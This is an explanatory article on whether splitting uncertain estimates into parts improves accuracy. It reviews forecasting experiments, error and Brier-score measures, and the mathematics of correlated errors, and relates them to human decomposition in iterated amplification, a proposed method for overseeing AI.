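# Does breaking up uncertain long-run estimates make them more accurate? Evidence from judgmental forecasting and its bearing on AI oversight

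## What does it mean to break up an estimate, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

In research on judgment and forecasting, decomposition means splitting a quantity or question into parts, estimating each part, and combining the estimates by an explicit rule. A company does this when it forecasts its sales region by region, and a physicist does it when working out an unfamiliar number on the back of an envelope. Researchers have compared decomposition with plain guessing since the 1970s, and have found that it sometimes improves accuracy a great deal and sometimes makes it worse. Whether it works now also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because one proposal for supervising very capable systems depends on people being able to answer hard questions by dividing them up.

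Suppose an AI system draws up a transit plan for a growing city. The lines would take years to build, and the most important effects, on travel, housing and the city's debts, would appear in about twenty years. Someone has to rate the plan today, perhaps to decide whether to adopt it or to train the AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses a similar case. An AI could learn to imitate human ratings of transit designs, but those ratings may be far from the best possible. If it learned from how transit systems turn out instead, each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

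One judge might read the plan and give it a score. Another might first ask how useful the network would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong, and then split those questions again. Usefulness depends partly on how many people will ride, which the judge could estimate by correcting current ridership for measurement problems and extending the trend. The judge could estimate construction cost from comparable projects, adjusting for how this one differs. The second judge must then combine these smaller estimates into one rating.

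The first judge uses holistic judgment, which means estimating the target directly, with no explicit parts. Much of the experimental literature calls this direct or global estimation. "Holistic" describes the procedure, not what goes on in the judge's head. In an early experiment, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, noted that people given the undivided question could split it up themselves, though few wrote down any calculations.

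People can leave much of what they know unused when they answer a direct question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. If asked for its yearly circulation, most people would probably say they have no idea, but they would reject a figure above 100 million or below 1,000. People decompose an estimate into narrower questions in the hope of drawing out such knowledge.

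### Three kinds of decomposition

A multiplicative decomposition breaks an estimate into parts that are multiplied together. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, mention a firm that forecasts the size of its market and its share of that market, then multiplies the two. For example, a firm that expects shoppers to buy 200,000 bicycles next year, and expects to sell 5 percent of them, would forecast sales of 10,000.

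An additive decomposition estimates the parts of a total and adds them up. The same firm might expect to sell 4,000 bicycles in the north and 6,000 in the south, for a total of 10,000. MacGregor and Armstrong use "decomposition" only for multiplying parts and call adding them "segmentation". A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted at length in the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, uses "decomposition" for both, which is more convenient.

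Conditional decomposition applies to probabilities. The estimator picks a related event, judges how likely it is, judges the chance of the target event with and without it, and calculates the overall chance from these judgments. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes the technique this way. A traveller estimating the chance of a flight delay might put the chance of snow at 30 percent, the chance of a delay in snow at 60 percent, and the chance of a delay without snow at 10 percent. The chance of a delay is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25 percent. A related form covers events that require several steps to succeed in sequence. The estimator multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

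The last step in every case is recomposition, which combines the part estimates into an answer. For bicycles and flights, this is uncontroversial arithmetic. For the transit plan, someone has to decide how much a faster commute in one district is worth against years of construction noise in another, and how to weigh costs now against benefits much later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers in their transit example requires such value judgments.

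### A worked Fermi estimate

The best-known exercise in multiplicative decomposition comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his students how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. A quick estimate of an unfamiliar quantity from a few rough factors is now called a Fermi estimate. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner work through the puzzle in *Superforecasting*, in a passage reprinted by Outlook Business. The number of tuners depends on how much tuning the city needs in a year and how much one tuner can do in that time.

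They start with population. Chicago surely has more than 1.5 million people and fewer than 3.5 million, so they take the midpoint, 2.5 million. They guess that one person in a hundred owns a piano, and that schools, bars and concert halls own enough to double the total. That makes two pianos for every hundred people, or 50,000 pianos. Each needs tuning perhaps once a year, and a tuning takes perhaps two hours, which gives 100,000 hours of work. A tuner who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks puts in 2,000 hours but loses a fifth of them to travel, leaving 1,600. The whole calculation is

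2,500,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 2 ÷ 1,600 = 62.5 tuners.

Several of these factors are guesses, as the two writers admit. Splitting the question still leaves guesswork, but it lets a reader examine each guess and object to it.

This is easier to see in a second version of the same estimate, NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*. It assumes 3 million people in families of four, a piano in one family in five, and tuners who each service four pianos a day for 250 days a year, and arrives at 150 tuners.

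| Factor | Outlook Business | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Pianos per 100 people | 2 | 5 |
| Pianos in the city | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Tunings per piano per year | 1 | 1 |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 800 | 1,000 |
| Piano tuners | 62.5 | 150 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 2.4, and most of the gap comes from the number of pianos per person. The two people could investigate that difference by finding out how many households own a piano, whereas they would have had little to discuss if they had simply guessed 60 and 150.

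The psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, some of them duplicates. Both estimates are reasonably close to that count. But a famous puzzle that worked out well is weak evidence for the method, because nobody recorded what the same people would have guessed for the total directly. A fair test needs many questions, a comparison group that answers them without breaking them up, and a way of scoring the answers.

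### Three measures of accuracy

The usual score for an estimate of a quantity is the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, the true value is 10, so answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. If Chicago had exactly 83 tuners, the estimate of 62.5 would score 1.33 and the estimate of 150 would score 1.81.

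The ratio has no units, so an experimenter can compare errors in estimates of square miles with errors in estimates of bushels of wheat. To summarise many answers, researchers take the median or the geometric mean, an average that suits ratios (the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4). However, the measure does not distinguish guesses that are too high from guesses that are too low, and it makes no sense for a quantity that can be zero or negative, such as the net benefit of a transit plan.

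Forecasting researchers mostly use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of snow at 75 percent one day and 92 percent the next. It snows on both days, so the squared differences are 0.0625 and 0.0064, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.034. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

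Two versions of this scale are in use. The original, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier set out for the US Weather Bureau, adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so "snow" and "no snow" both count. It runs from 0 to 2, and for yes-or-no events it is always double the simpler version, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 is therefore fairly good on the original scale, but on the simpler one it is what a forecaster gets by always forecasting 50%. Scores from here on use the 0-to-1 scale unless noted.

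An example in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, shows what counts as a good score. It lists ten real forecasts of rain, whose score is 0.095 when halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30 percent every time, which would score 0.21. In practice, that forecaster would not know the 30 percent in advance and would use the base rate, which is how often it had rained on similar days in the past.

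Brier also wanted a score that nobody could improve by misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while claiming certainty gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, 60 percent of the statements they give a probability of 0.6 turn out to be true. People are often poorly calibrated. MacGregor and Armstrong asked their subjects how likely it was that each estimate was within 10 percent of the true figure. Subjects who had estimated each quantity without breaking it up expected, on average, 38.9 percent of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9 percent were.

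A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gave a 30 percent chance of rain on each of Brier's ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and knowledge, so a person can improve it either by stating more realistic probabilities or by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

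### From almanac facts to distant outcomes

Iterated amplification, an AI training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on breaking up questions. A person answers hard questions by splitting them among several copies of the current AI and combining the replies. The AI trains on the combined answers, and copies of the improved AI are used in the next round. The method depends on decomposition because no outside source supplies the correct answers, so the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the person splits the question and combines the replies.

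When the person and these assistants judge another AI's output together, they form an amplified overseer. The second judge of the transit plan is a modest version of one, working without assistants. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the problems, and they say their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Research on human estimators and forecasters is an obvious place to look for evidence on that.

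Most of that research, however, uses different kinds of questions from the overseer's. Many of the experiments use facts that the experimenter can look up. Armstrong and colleagues asked how many families lived in the United States in 1970, and took the answer, 57 million, from the *World Almanac*. MacGregor and Armstrong drew on almanacs and fact books, and *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* used 32 general-knowledge questions. Forecasting tournaments use questions about future events, but most of these are settled within a year or so. In September 2011, for instance, the organisers of one tournament asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

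Tests that run for decades are rare. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) could score forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years only because experts had made them in 1988 and 1997. Old forecasts that nobody designed for scoring are often too vague to mark right or wrong. Open Philanthropy points out in a review of the subject that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check, because the statistics they refer to may no longer be reliable, or even exist, when the date arrives.

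The transit plan differs from an almanac question in more than its date. The number of families in a country is by definition the population divided by the average family size, so an estimator who gets both parts right also gets the answer right. No such identity links a transit plan to the state of a city twenty years later. A judge who carefully split the question in 2005 would probably have left out ride-hailing apps or the spread of remote work, and would have had no early results from which to learn that the list of parts was incomplete. Even after twenty years, the judge could not be fully sure which of two designs was better, because the city would have built at most one of them. Evidence that splitting helps people estimate a wheat harvest therefore applies to the overseer only to the extent that the reasons it helps with wheat also hold for outcomes of this kind.

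## Why should splitting an estimate reduce error, and when does it add error?

Splitting an estimate can draw out knowledge that a judge wouldn't use when answering the question directly. It can also reduce error because errors in different parts partly cancel. A short calculation shows how much cancellation to expect and how easily a judge can lose it.

### The error of a product

Suppose a target is the product of several parts, and a judge estimates each part. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let e₁ be the logarithm of the first estimate divided by its true value, e₂ the same for the second, and so on up to the last part, k. The log error of the final answer is then

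E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

In base-10 logarithms, an error E of 1 means the estimate is ten times the true value, −1 means it is a tenth of the true value, and 0.3 means it is about double. The absolute value of E is the logarithm of the error ratio.

Each part's error has an average, which is its bias, and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the error scatters around that average. The scatter is often called noise. For the sum,

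bias of E = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ

variance of E = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ² + 2 × (the covariances of all pairs of parts).

The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. It is positive if a judge who overestimates one part also tends to overestimate the other.

A judge who estimates the target as a whole might have an error with a standard deviation of 1.0 in log10 units, so the answers are typically wrong by a factor of about ten. A second judge splits the target into four parts and has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each, or a factor of about two. If the four errors are independent, their variances add up to 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. The standard deviation of the combined estimate is then 0.6, or a factor of about four.

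Four parts make six pairs, so if every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance rises to 0.36 + 1.08ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The second judge has then made four times as many estimates for almost no gain in accuracy. The gain disappears at a correlation of about 0.59, and above that the holistic judge is more accurate.

| Correlation between parts | Standard deviation of the answer (log10) | Typical error factor |
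|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 |
| 0.59 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 16 |

Biases add on the log scale, so they multiply on the ordinary scale. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). With four such parts, the product is 107 percent too high, more than double the true figure, even though a judge could regard each estimate as quite good.

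### Why noise cancels and shared bias does not

Suppose an answer is the product of four estimates, each wrong by a factor of two and independently as likely to be too high as too low. There are sixteen equally likely combinations of highs and lows. In six of them, two estimates are high and two are low, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. In eight, three estimates err in one direction and one in the other, so the answer is wrong by a factor of four. In the remaining two, all four err in the same direction, and the answer is wrong by a factor of sixteen. But if the judge generally tends to guess high, the sixteenfold error is no longer rare.

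The correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example can be read in the same way. It arises if half of the variance in each part's error comes from a common source, such as optimism, and the other half is specific to that part. The four independent halves add 0.18 to the variance of the answer. The common source pushes all four parts in the same direction, so it adds 0.72, or four-fifths of the total.

Asking more people does not solve this problem. Averaging the log estimates of a hundred judges who split a question in the same way reduces their individual noise to a tenth, but leaves any bias they all share unchanged.

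Errors in the parts of an estimate do less harm when the parts are added than when they are multiplied. A firm might forecast sales of 1,000 bicycles in each of ten regions, with a standard deviation of 300 in each. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 950 bicycles, or 9.5 percent of the total, compared with 30 percent for a single region. If the firm is 20 percent too optimistic in every region, the total is still 20 percent too high, whereas the same bias in every factor of a product would compound. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* accordingly warns that multiplicative decomposition is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

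### Conditions for success

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for decomposition to succeed. The target should be hard to estimate, the judge's relative errors should be smaller for the parts than for the target, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly positively correlated. Negative correlation is better, because the errors tend to offset each other.

The variance formula shows that making each part somewhat easier to estimate than the whole is not enough to meet the second condition. Four independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, are all easier to estimate than a target with a standard deviation of 1.0, but their product has a standard deviation of 1.2. For splitting to reduce error with equally noisy, independent parts, the noise in each must be less than half the noise in the direct estimate if there are four parts, and less than a third if there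 are nine.

This is also why splitting should be used for quantities that are hard to estimate. If someone already knows a figure to within a few percent, splitting it would help only if they knew each part even more precisely, and few people do.

A judge who does not know the true answer cannot measure these errors directly. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking a group of people for both direct and recombined estimates and comparing the interquartile range of each set (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If the direct estimates are closer together, the group should not split the question. One item in their 1994 experiment, the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year, would have failed this check. Estimates of each part varied as much as direct estimates of the total, and splitting increased the spread from 1.0 to 2.1 on the log scale.

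The check takes little effort, but it detects only noise. If everyone in the group makes the same mistake about a part, their answers will be close together and the decomposition will look better than it is.

### Random error in probabilities

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, studied the corresponding problem for probabilities. They used a psychometric measurement model. In such models, the number a person states is an underlying judgment plus a random error, which would probably differ if the person were asked again on another day. They derived the random error of a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its component judgments, then calculated the percentage change in error compared with direct assessment.

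The flight-delay example shows roughly how such a calculation works. Write q for the chance of snow, and a and b for the chances of a delay with and without it, so that the overall chance is qa + (1 − q)b. If the errors in the three judgments are small and independent, the variance of the result is approximately

q²σₐ² + (1 − q)²σ_b² + (a − b)²σ_q².

The first two terms are the errors in the conditional judgments, each weighted by how often it applies. The weights add up to 1, so their squares add up to less than 1, which is why splitting can reduce error. The last term is the error added by having to estimate the chance of snow. It is larger when snow makes a big difference to delays.

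With q = 0.3, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on every judgment, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points, barely better than the 10 points of a direct estimate. If snow had a 50 percent chance and made little difference to delays, the standard deviation would be about 7 points. If snow had only a 5 percent chance but made the same large difference, it would be about 11 points, and the traveller would do better not to split the question.

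Random error of this sort concerns consistency. A traveller who always overestimates the effect of snow may give very consistent answers that are all too high. Don Kleinmuntz, one of the three researchers, described a later programme of experiments in *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*. Its aim was to estimate systematic and random error separately and to find out whether decomposition leads to better probabilities.

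Simulations can also make the gain look larger than it is. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the chance that an opponent, such as a cybercriminal, will attack in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. In the direct method, an expert states the chance. The simulation assumed that this answer could be anything from 0 to 1, provided that an attack was at least as likely without a defence as with one. In the decomposed method, the expert gives ranges for the value that the attacker might place on not attacking and for the chance of success that the attacker might expect. A computer then draws from these ranges many times and counts how often an attack would be worthwhile.

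The variance fell from 0.056 with the direct method to about 0.00002 with the decomposed one. Ríos Insua and colleagues conclude that decomposition tends to be more precise unless the direct information is already very good. But the smaller variance is almost exactly what random sampling in the computer calculation would produce. Estimating a probability of two-thirds from 10,000 random draws gives a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000022. More draws would reduce it, however little the expert knew about the attacker. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that splitting the estimate made the expert's judgment more precise.

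### How far to split, and how to recombine

Splitting a question into more cases spreads random error over more judgments, but each extra case also requires another probability, so ten cases aren't necessarily better than two. For example, a traveller who considers light snow, heavy snow, fog and strikes separately has to estimate how likely each one is.

Earlier analyses of this trade-off assumed that certain quantities, including the precision of each judgment and how informative the split is, stay the same as the number of events grows. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) argues that this is unreasonable and, for some of these quantities, mathematically impossible. For instance, the probabilities of the events must add up to 1, so if an estimator divides the future into forty cases, the probabilities average 2.5 percent and the errors in them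 cannot average 10 percentage points. When the paper lets these quantities change with the number of events, three outcomes are possible: splitting never helps, it always helps, or it helps only near the best number of events. Earlier work had not found the case in which it always helps.

The choice of events matters as well as their number. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradòttir and Bier, 1998) models how that choice affects precision. When the estimator knows the probabilities of the events reasonably well, the results resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups whose members are similar to each other but different from members of other groups. Snow is a good event by this standard if delays are common on snowy days and rare on others.

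Such an event can make the conditional judgments easier, but it also makes the estimate depend more on the chance of snow. In the flight example, suppose thinking about snowy and clear days separately reduces the error in each conditional judgment from 10 points to 5. The final error falls to about 6 points if the traveller's estimate of the chance of snow has a standard deviation of 10 points, but rises to about 13 if the standard deviation is 25.

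Adding parts to a product involves a similar trade-off. If each part has an independent error of 0.3, a product of eleven parts is about as accurate as the holistic estimate with an error of 1.0, and a product of twelve is worse. Splitting a part further helps only if the new parts have a smaller combined error than the part they replace. If a judge can estimate the number of pianos in Chicago with an error of 0.3, estimating population and pianos per person instead helps only if their combined error is below 0.3.

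People also split evaluations, by scoring an option on several attributes and adding up the weighted scores. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) analysed how random error accumulates in these scores and when they are more consistent than scores given to the option as a whole. *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) analysed a similar scoring method mathematically and found that the variance of a score usually falls as attributes are added, but by less each time. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992), an empirical comparison, found that decomposition improved the quality of the judgments, but that the number of attributes did not seem to affect random error significantly. Most of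 the benefit may therefore come from the first few splits.

Mosleh and Bier (1992) argue in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that how far an estimate is split and how its parts are recombined can both significantly affect the result. They give examples in which poor choices lead to significant inaccuracies.

An expert who estimates every part perfectly can still give a poor forecast by combining the parts with the wrong rule. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compares rules for forecasting whether an opponent will act. The expert estimates the opponent's chance of success and the minimum chance at which the opponent would think it worth trying. Suppose these are 60 percent and 40 percent. If the opponent always takes the option with the higher expected value, the forecast is that he will certainly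 act. If the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value, the forecast is 60 percent. Under a standard rule from economics, in which the chance is proportional to the exponential of the value, it is 55 percent.

### Why parts need ranges

Multiplying one best guess for each part can be very misleading when the question is how likely an extreme outcome is. The best-known example is the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans could detect. It is a product of seven factors:

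- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets around each such star
- the fraction of those planets on which life begins
- the fraction of those on which intelligence develops
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable
- the number of years for which they remain detectable

Many published estimates of the number of other civilisations are large, yet nobody has found any sign of one. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, results from using single values for extremely uncertain factors.

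Sandberg and colleagues begin with a simplified example, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has produced intelligent life. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Someone who uses the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor gets a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance that there are none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45 percent of the time.

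The average number of stars with intelligent life is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But in the second calculation, a minority of draws with very high values accounts for much of that average, and the median is only about nine. The single-value calculation leaves out the many draws in which several low factors make intelligent life so rare that the galaxy is likely to be empty.

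Sandberg and colleagues then gave each factor in the real equation a distribution to represent current scientific uncertainty. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52 percent chance that the number was below one. Because they had chosen these distributions themselves, they also tried picking each factor at random from values that other researchers had published, which gave a 30 percent chance of a number below one. Although the two probabilities are far apart, an empty galaxy would not be surprising under either.

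Most of the uncertainty came from the rate at which life begins, which was given a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with all the other factors fixed at the most optimistic published values, there was a 41 percent chance of a number below one. This follows from the way variances add. If one part of a product has an error of 0.9 on the log scale and three others each have an error of 0.1, the answer has an error of 0.92. Knowing the other three parts perfectly would only reduce it to 0.90. A judge who writes down a range for each part, rather than a single value, can more easily see where more research would be useful.

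Forecasters who use ranges still need to think about correlation. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent in their main calculation. They also tested two ways the factors might be related, such as life spreading between planets, and found only modest effects. The effect could be much larger in other problems, as the four-part example shows.

### Comparing two options

A city choosing between two transit designs needs to know which is better, but may not need to know exactly how good each one is. This can make the judge's task much easier, because an error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor does not change their ratio.

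Suppose a judge estimates the ridership of each design as a product of four independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. Three parts are the same for both designs: the city's population, the number of trips per person, and the fraction of trips long enough for public transport. Only the fourth, the fraction of those trips that the design would attract, differs. When the judge divides one estimate by the other, the three shared parts cancel, so the log of the ratio has a variance of 0.09 + 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If the two designs had no parts in common, the standard deviation would be 0.85.

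For a holistic judge with an error of 1.0 on each design, the standard deviation of the log ratio is 1.41 if the two errors are independent. Suppose one design would attract twice as many riders as the other. If the errors are normally distributed, the judge who uses shared parts would rank the designs correctly about 76 percent of the time, and the holistic judge about 58 percent.

This comparison is unfair to the holistic judge. Someone who is too optimistic about one tram line is likely to be too optimistic about a similar one, and that shared optimism also cancels when the two estimates are compared. If the holistic judge's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the log ratio falls from 1.41 to 1.0. If the correlation is 0.91, it falls to 0.42, and the decomposition has no advantage. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of the same line, but less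 so for a tram network and a road tunnel. The judge who splits the question may also make similar errors on the one part that differs, which would further reduce the error in that judge's comparison.

Cho found some experimental evidence that splitting does less for rankings than for scores. Subjects rated six hypothetical jobs in two identical sessions, two weeks apart. They used four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes. With more attributes, the scores changed less between sessions, but the correlation between the two sets of scores did not improve significantly. Some raters may have been more generous in one session than in the other, which would change all of their overall ratings without changing which job they preferred. The experiment measured only whether people agreed with their earlier judgments, so it cannot show which method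 produced better choices.

Shared errors also stop cancelling when the decision depends on more than the ratio between two estimates. Suppose the judge expects one design to carry 50,000 riders a day and the other 40,000, and the first is worth its higher cost only if it carries at least 8,000 more. If the judge has overestimated the city's future population by 50 percent, the true figures are about 33,300 and 26,700. The first design still carries 25 percent more riders, as the judge predicted, but the difference is only about 6,700, so the city should choose the cheaper one.

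## What did experiments on estimating quantities find?

Experiments since 1975 have mostly found that breaking an estimate into parts helps people estimate very large numbers they know little about, such as the number of car accidents in a year. With smaller or more familiar quantities, it has made little difference or made the estimates worse. Some of the gains are huge, but the best-known figure for the typical gain is too high.

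### Five questions for business students

Armstrong and colleagues tested 151 students at the Wharton School on up to five questions. About half of each class answered directly. The others estimated the parts of each quantity, using a breakdown that two of the researchers and another professor had written before they knew the answers. The three had tried to choose parts that people would know something about and that mattered about equally. They also asked for percentages where they could, because those estimates can't exceed 100.

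The question about the number of families in the United States had only two parts, population and average family size, while the question about the weight of tobacco produced in 1969 had 14. For the tobacco question, students estimated the population, the percentage of people who used each of cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, how much each kind of user consumed per day, how much of each product made up a pound, and the share of the crop that was exported.

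The table gives the median error ratio for direct answers, then for split ones. Group 1 answered only three of the questions.

| Question | True answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 57 million | – | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
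| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Contest postcards | 66.5 million | – | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in one. It also made very large errors less common. Across the three groups, 64 percent of the direct estimates for tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the split estimates.

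The gain varied widely. On tobacco, splitting cut the median error from 103.2 to 2.1 in Group 1, but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in Group 3. Most of that variation came from the direct answers. Group 1 was told that the task would take less than 15 minutes, while Group 3 was told to use the full 15. Students who spend longer on an undivided question may do some of the splitting in their heads. The groups also differed in the wording and order of the questions, so the experiment cannot show whether time explains the difference. The pattern does fit a remark by Baron (1991), in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, that splitting helps when thinking is otherwise poor and may interfere when it is adequate.

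The postcard question concerned a contest in which Philadelphia high schools competed for a free rock concert by sending in handwritten cards advertising chewing gum. In Group 2, splitting the question reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful. An answer too low by that factor puts the number of cards at 450,000.

Most of the difficulty was in estimating how many cards each participant wrote. If the area had 5 million people and 7 percent were in high school, there were 350,000 students. Even if all of them took part, each would have had to write 190 cards. Few people would guess that number, and knowing the exact population would not help them.

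The postcard question also shows how little feel people have for numbers this large. The 1975 paper misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, which would mean 190,000 cards per student. MacGregor and Armstrong report that other papers repeated the figure and nobody questioned it.

### Sixteen questions and five kinds of help

In *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) varied how much help people received in answering 16 questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ. One group received each question broken into parts, with instructions for combining them, and another received the same parts without the instructions. Two more groups listed relevant factors themselves. One of these then estimated each factor, and the other went straight to the answer. A fifth group received no help. People given more structure generally answered more accurately and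 agreed more with each other.

MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed these results to see where splitting had helped. On six questions, including the amount of petrol and the number of cigarettes, the answers had more than seven digits and direct estimates varied widely. Splitting reduced the median error ratio on these from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The other five questions fit neither category.

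These are errors in each group's average answer, so they leave out most of the noise in individual answers. If the average is wrong by a factor of 99, most people were wrong in the same direction. Splitting removed much of this shared bias.

The same reanalysis classified four of the 1975 results and found that splitting improved accuracy in all of them, with the largest gains on three extreme and uncertain quantities. Earlier researchers had thought splitting was widely useful and unlikely to do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong expected it to help only when a quantity was both extreme and uncertain, and they designed a new experiment to test this.

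### A 20-fold improvement?

For their 1994 experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to estimate quantities directly or to work through breakdowns that the researchers had written. The participants made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Six of the true answers had at least seven digits, and the other four had at most four digits.

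The last column below is the direct error divided by the split error. A figure above 1 means that splitting helped.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct error | Split error | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
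| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
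| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Splitting improved accuracy on five of the six large quantities, and MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". They got this figure by subtracting the split estimate's error from the direct estimate's error for each quantity and taking the median of the six differences, 19.78.

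However, the difference between two error ratios does not show how many times more accurate the answers became. The difference is 20 when splitting reduces an error ratio from 120 to 100, which leaves the answers wildly wrong, and also when it reduces the ratio from 21 to 1, which makes them perfect. Dividing the errors question by question gives a median improvement by a factor of about 4. The gains on shoes and trousers were too small to be statistically significant.

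Subtraction exaggerates the harm to estimates of the small quantities in the same way. According to the paper, splitting increased the median error on these four questions by 458 percent. Division gives a median increase of about 48 percent, although the error on the question about Argentine immigrants rose almost tenfold.

Even the median improvement of 4 depends heavily on one question, about the area of the United States. In the reanalysis of the older studies, a quantity needed more than seven digits to count as extreme. MacGregor and Armstrong lowered the threshold to seven digits for the new experiment, which allowed this question to count. The median improvement on the other five questions would be 1.7.

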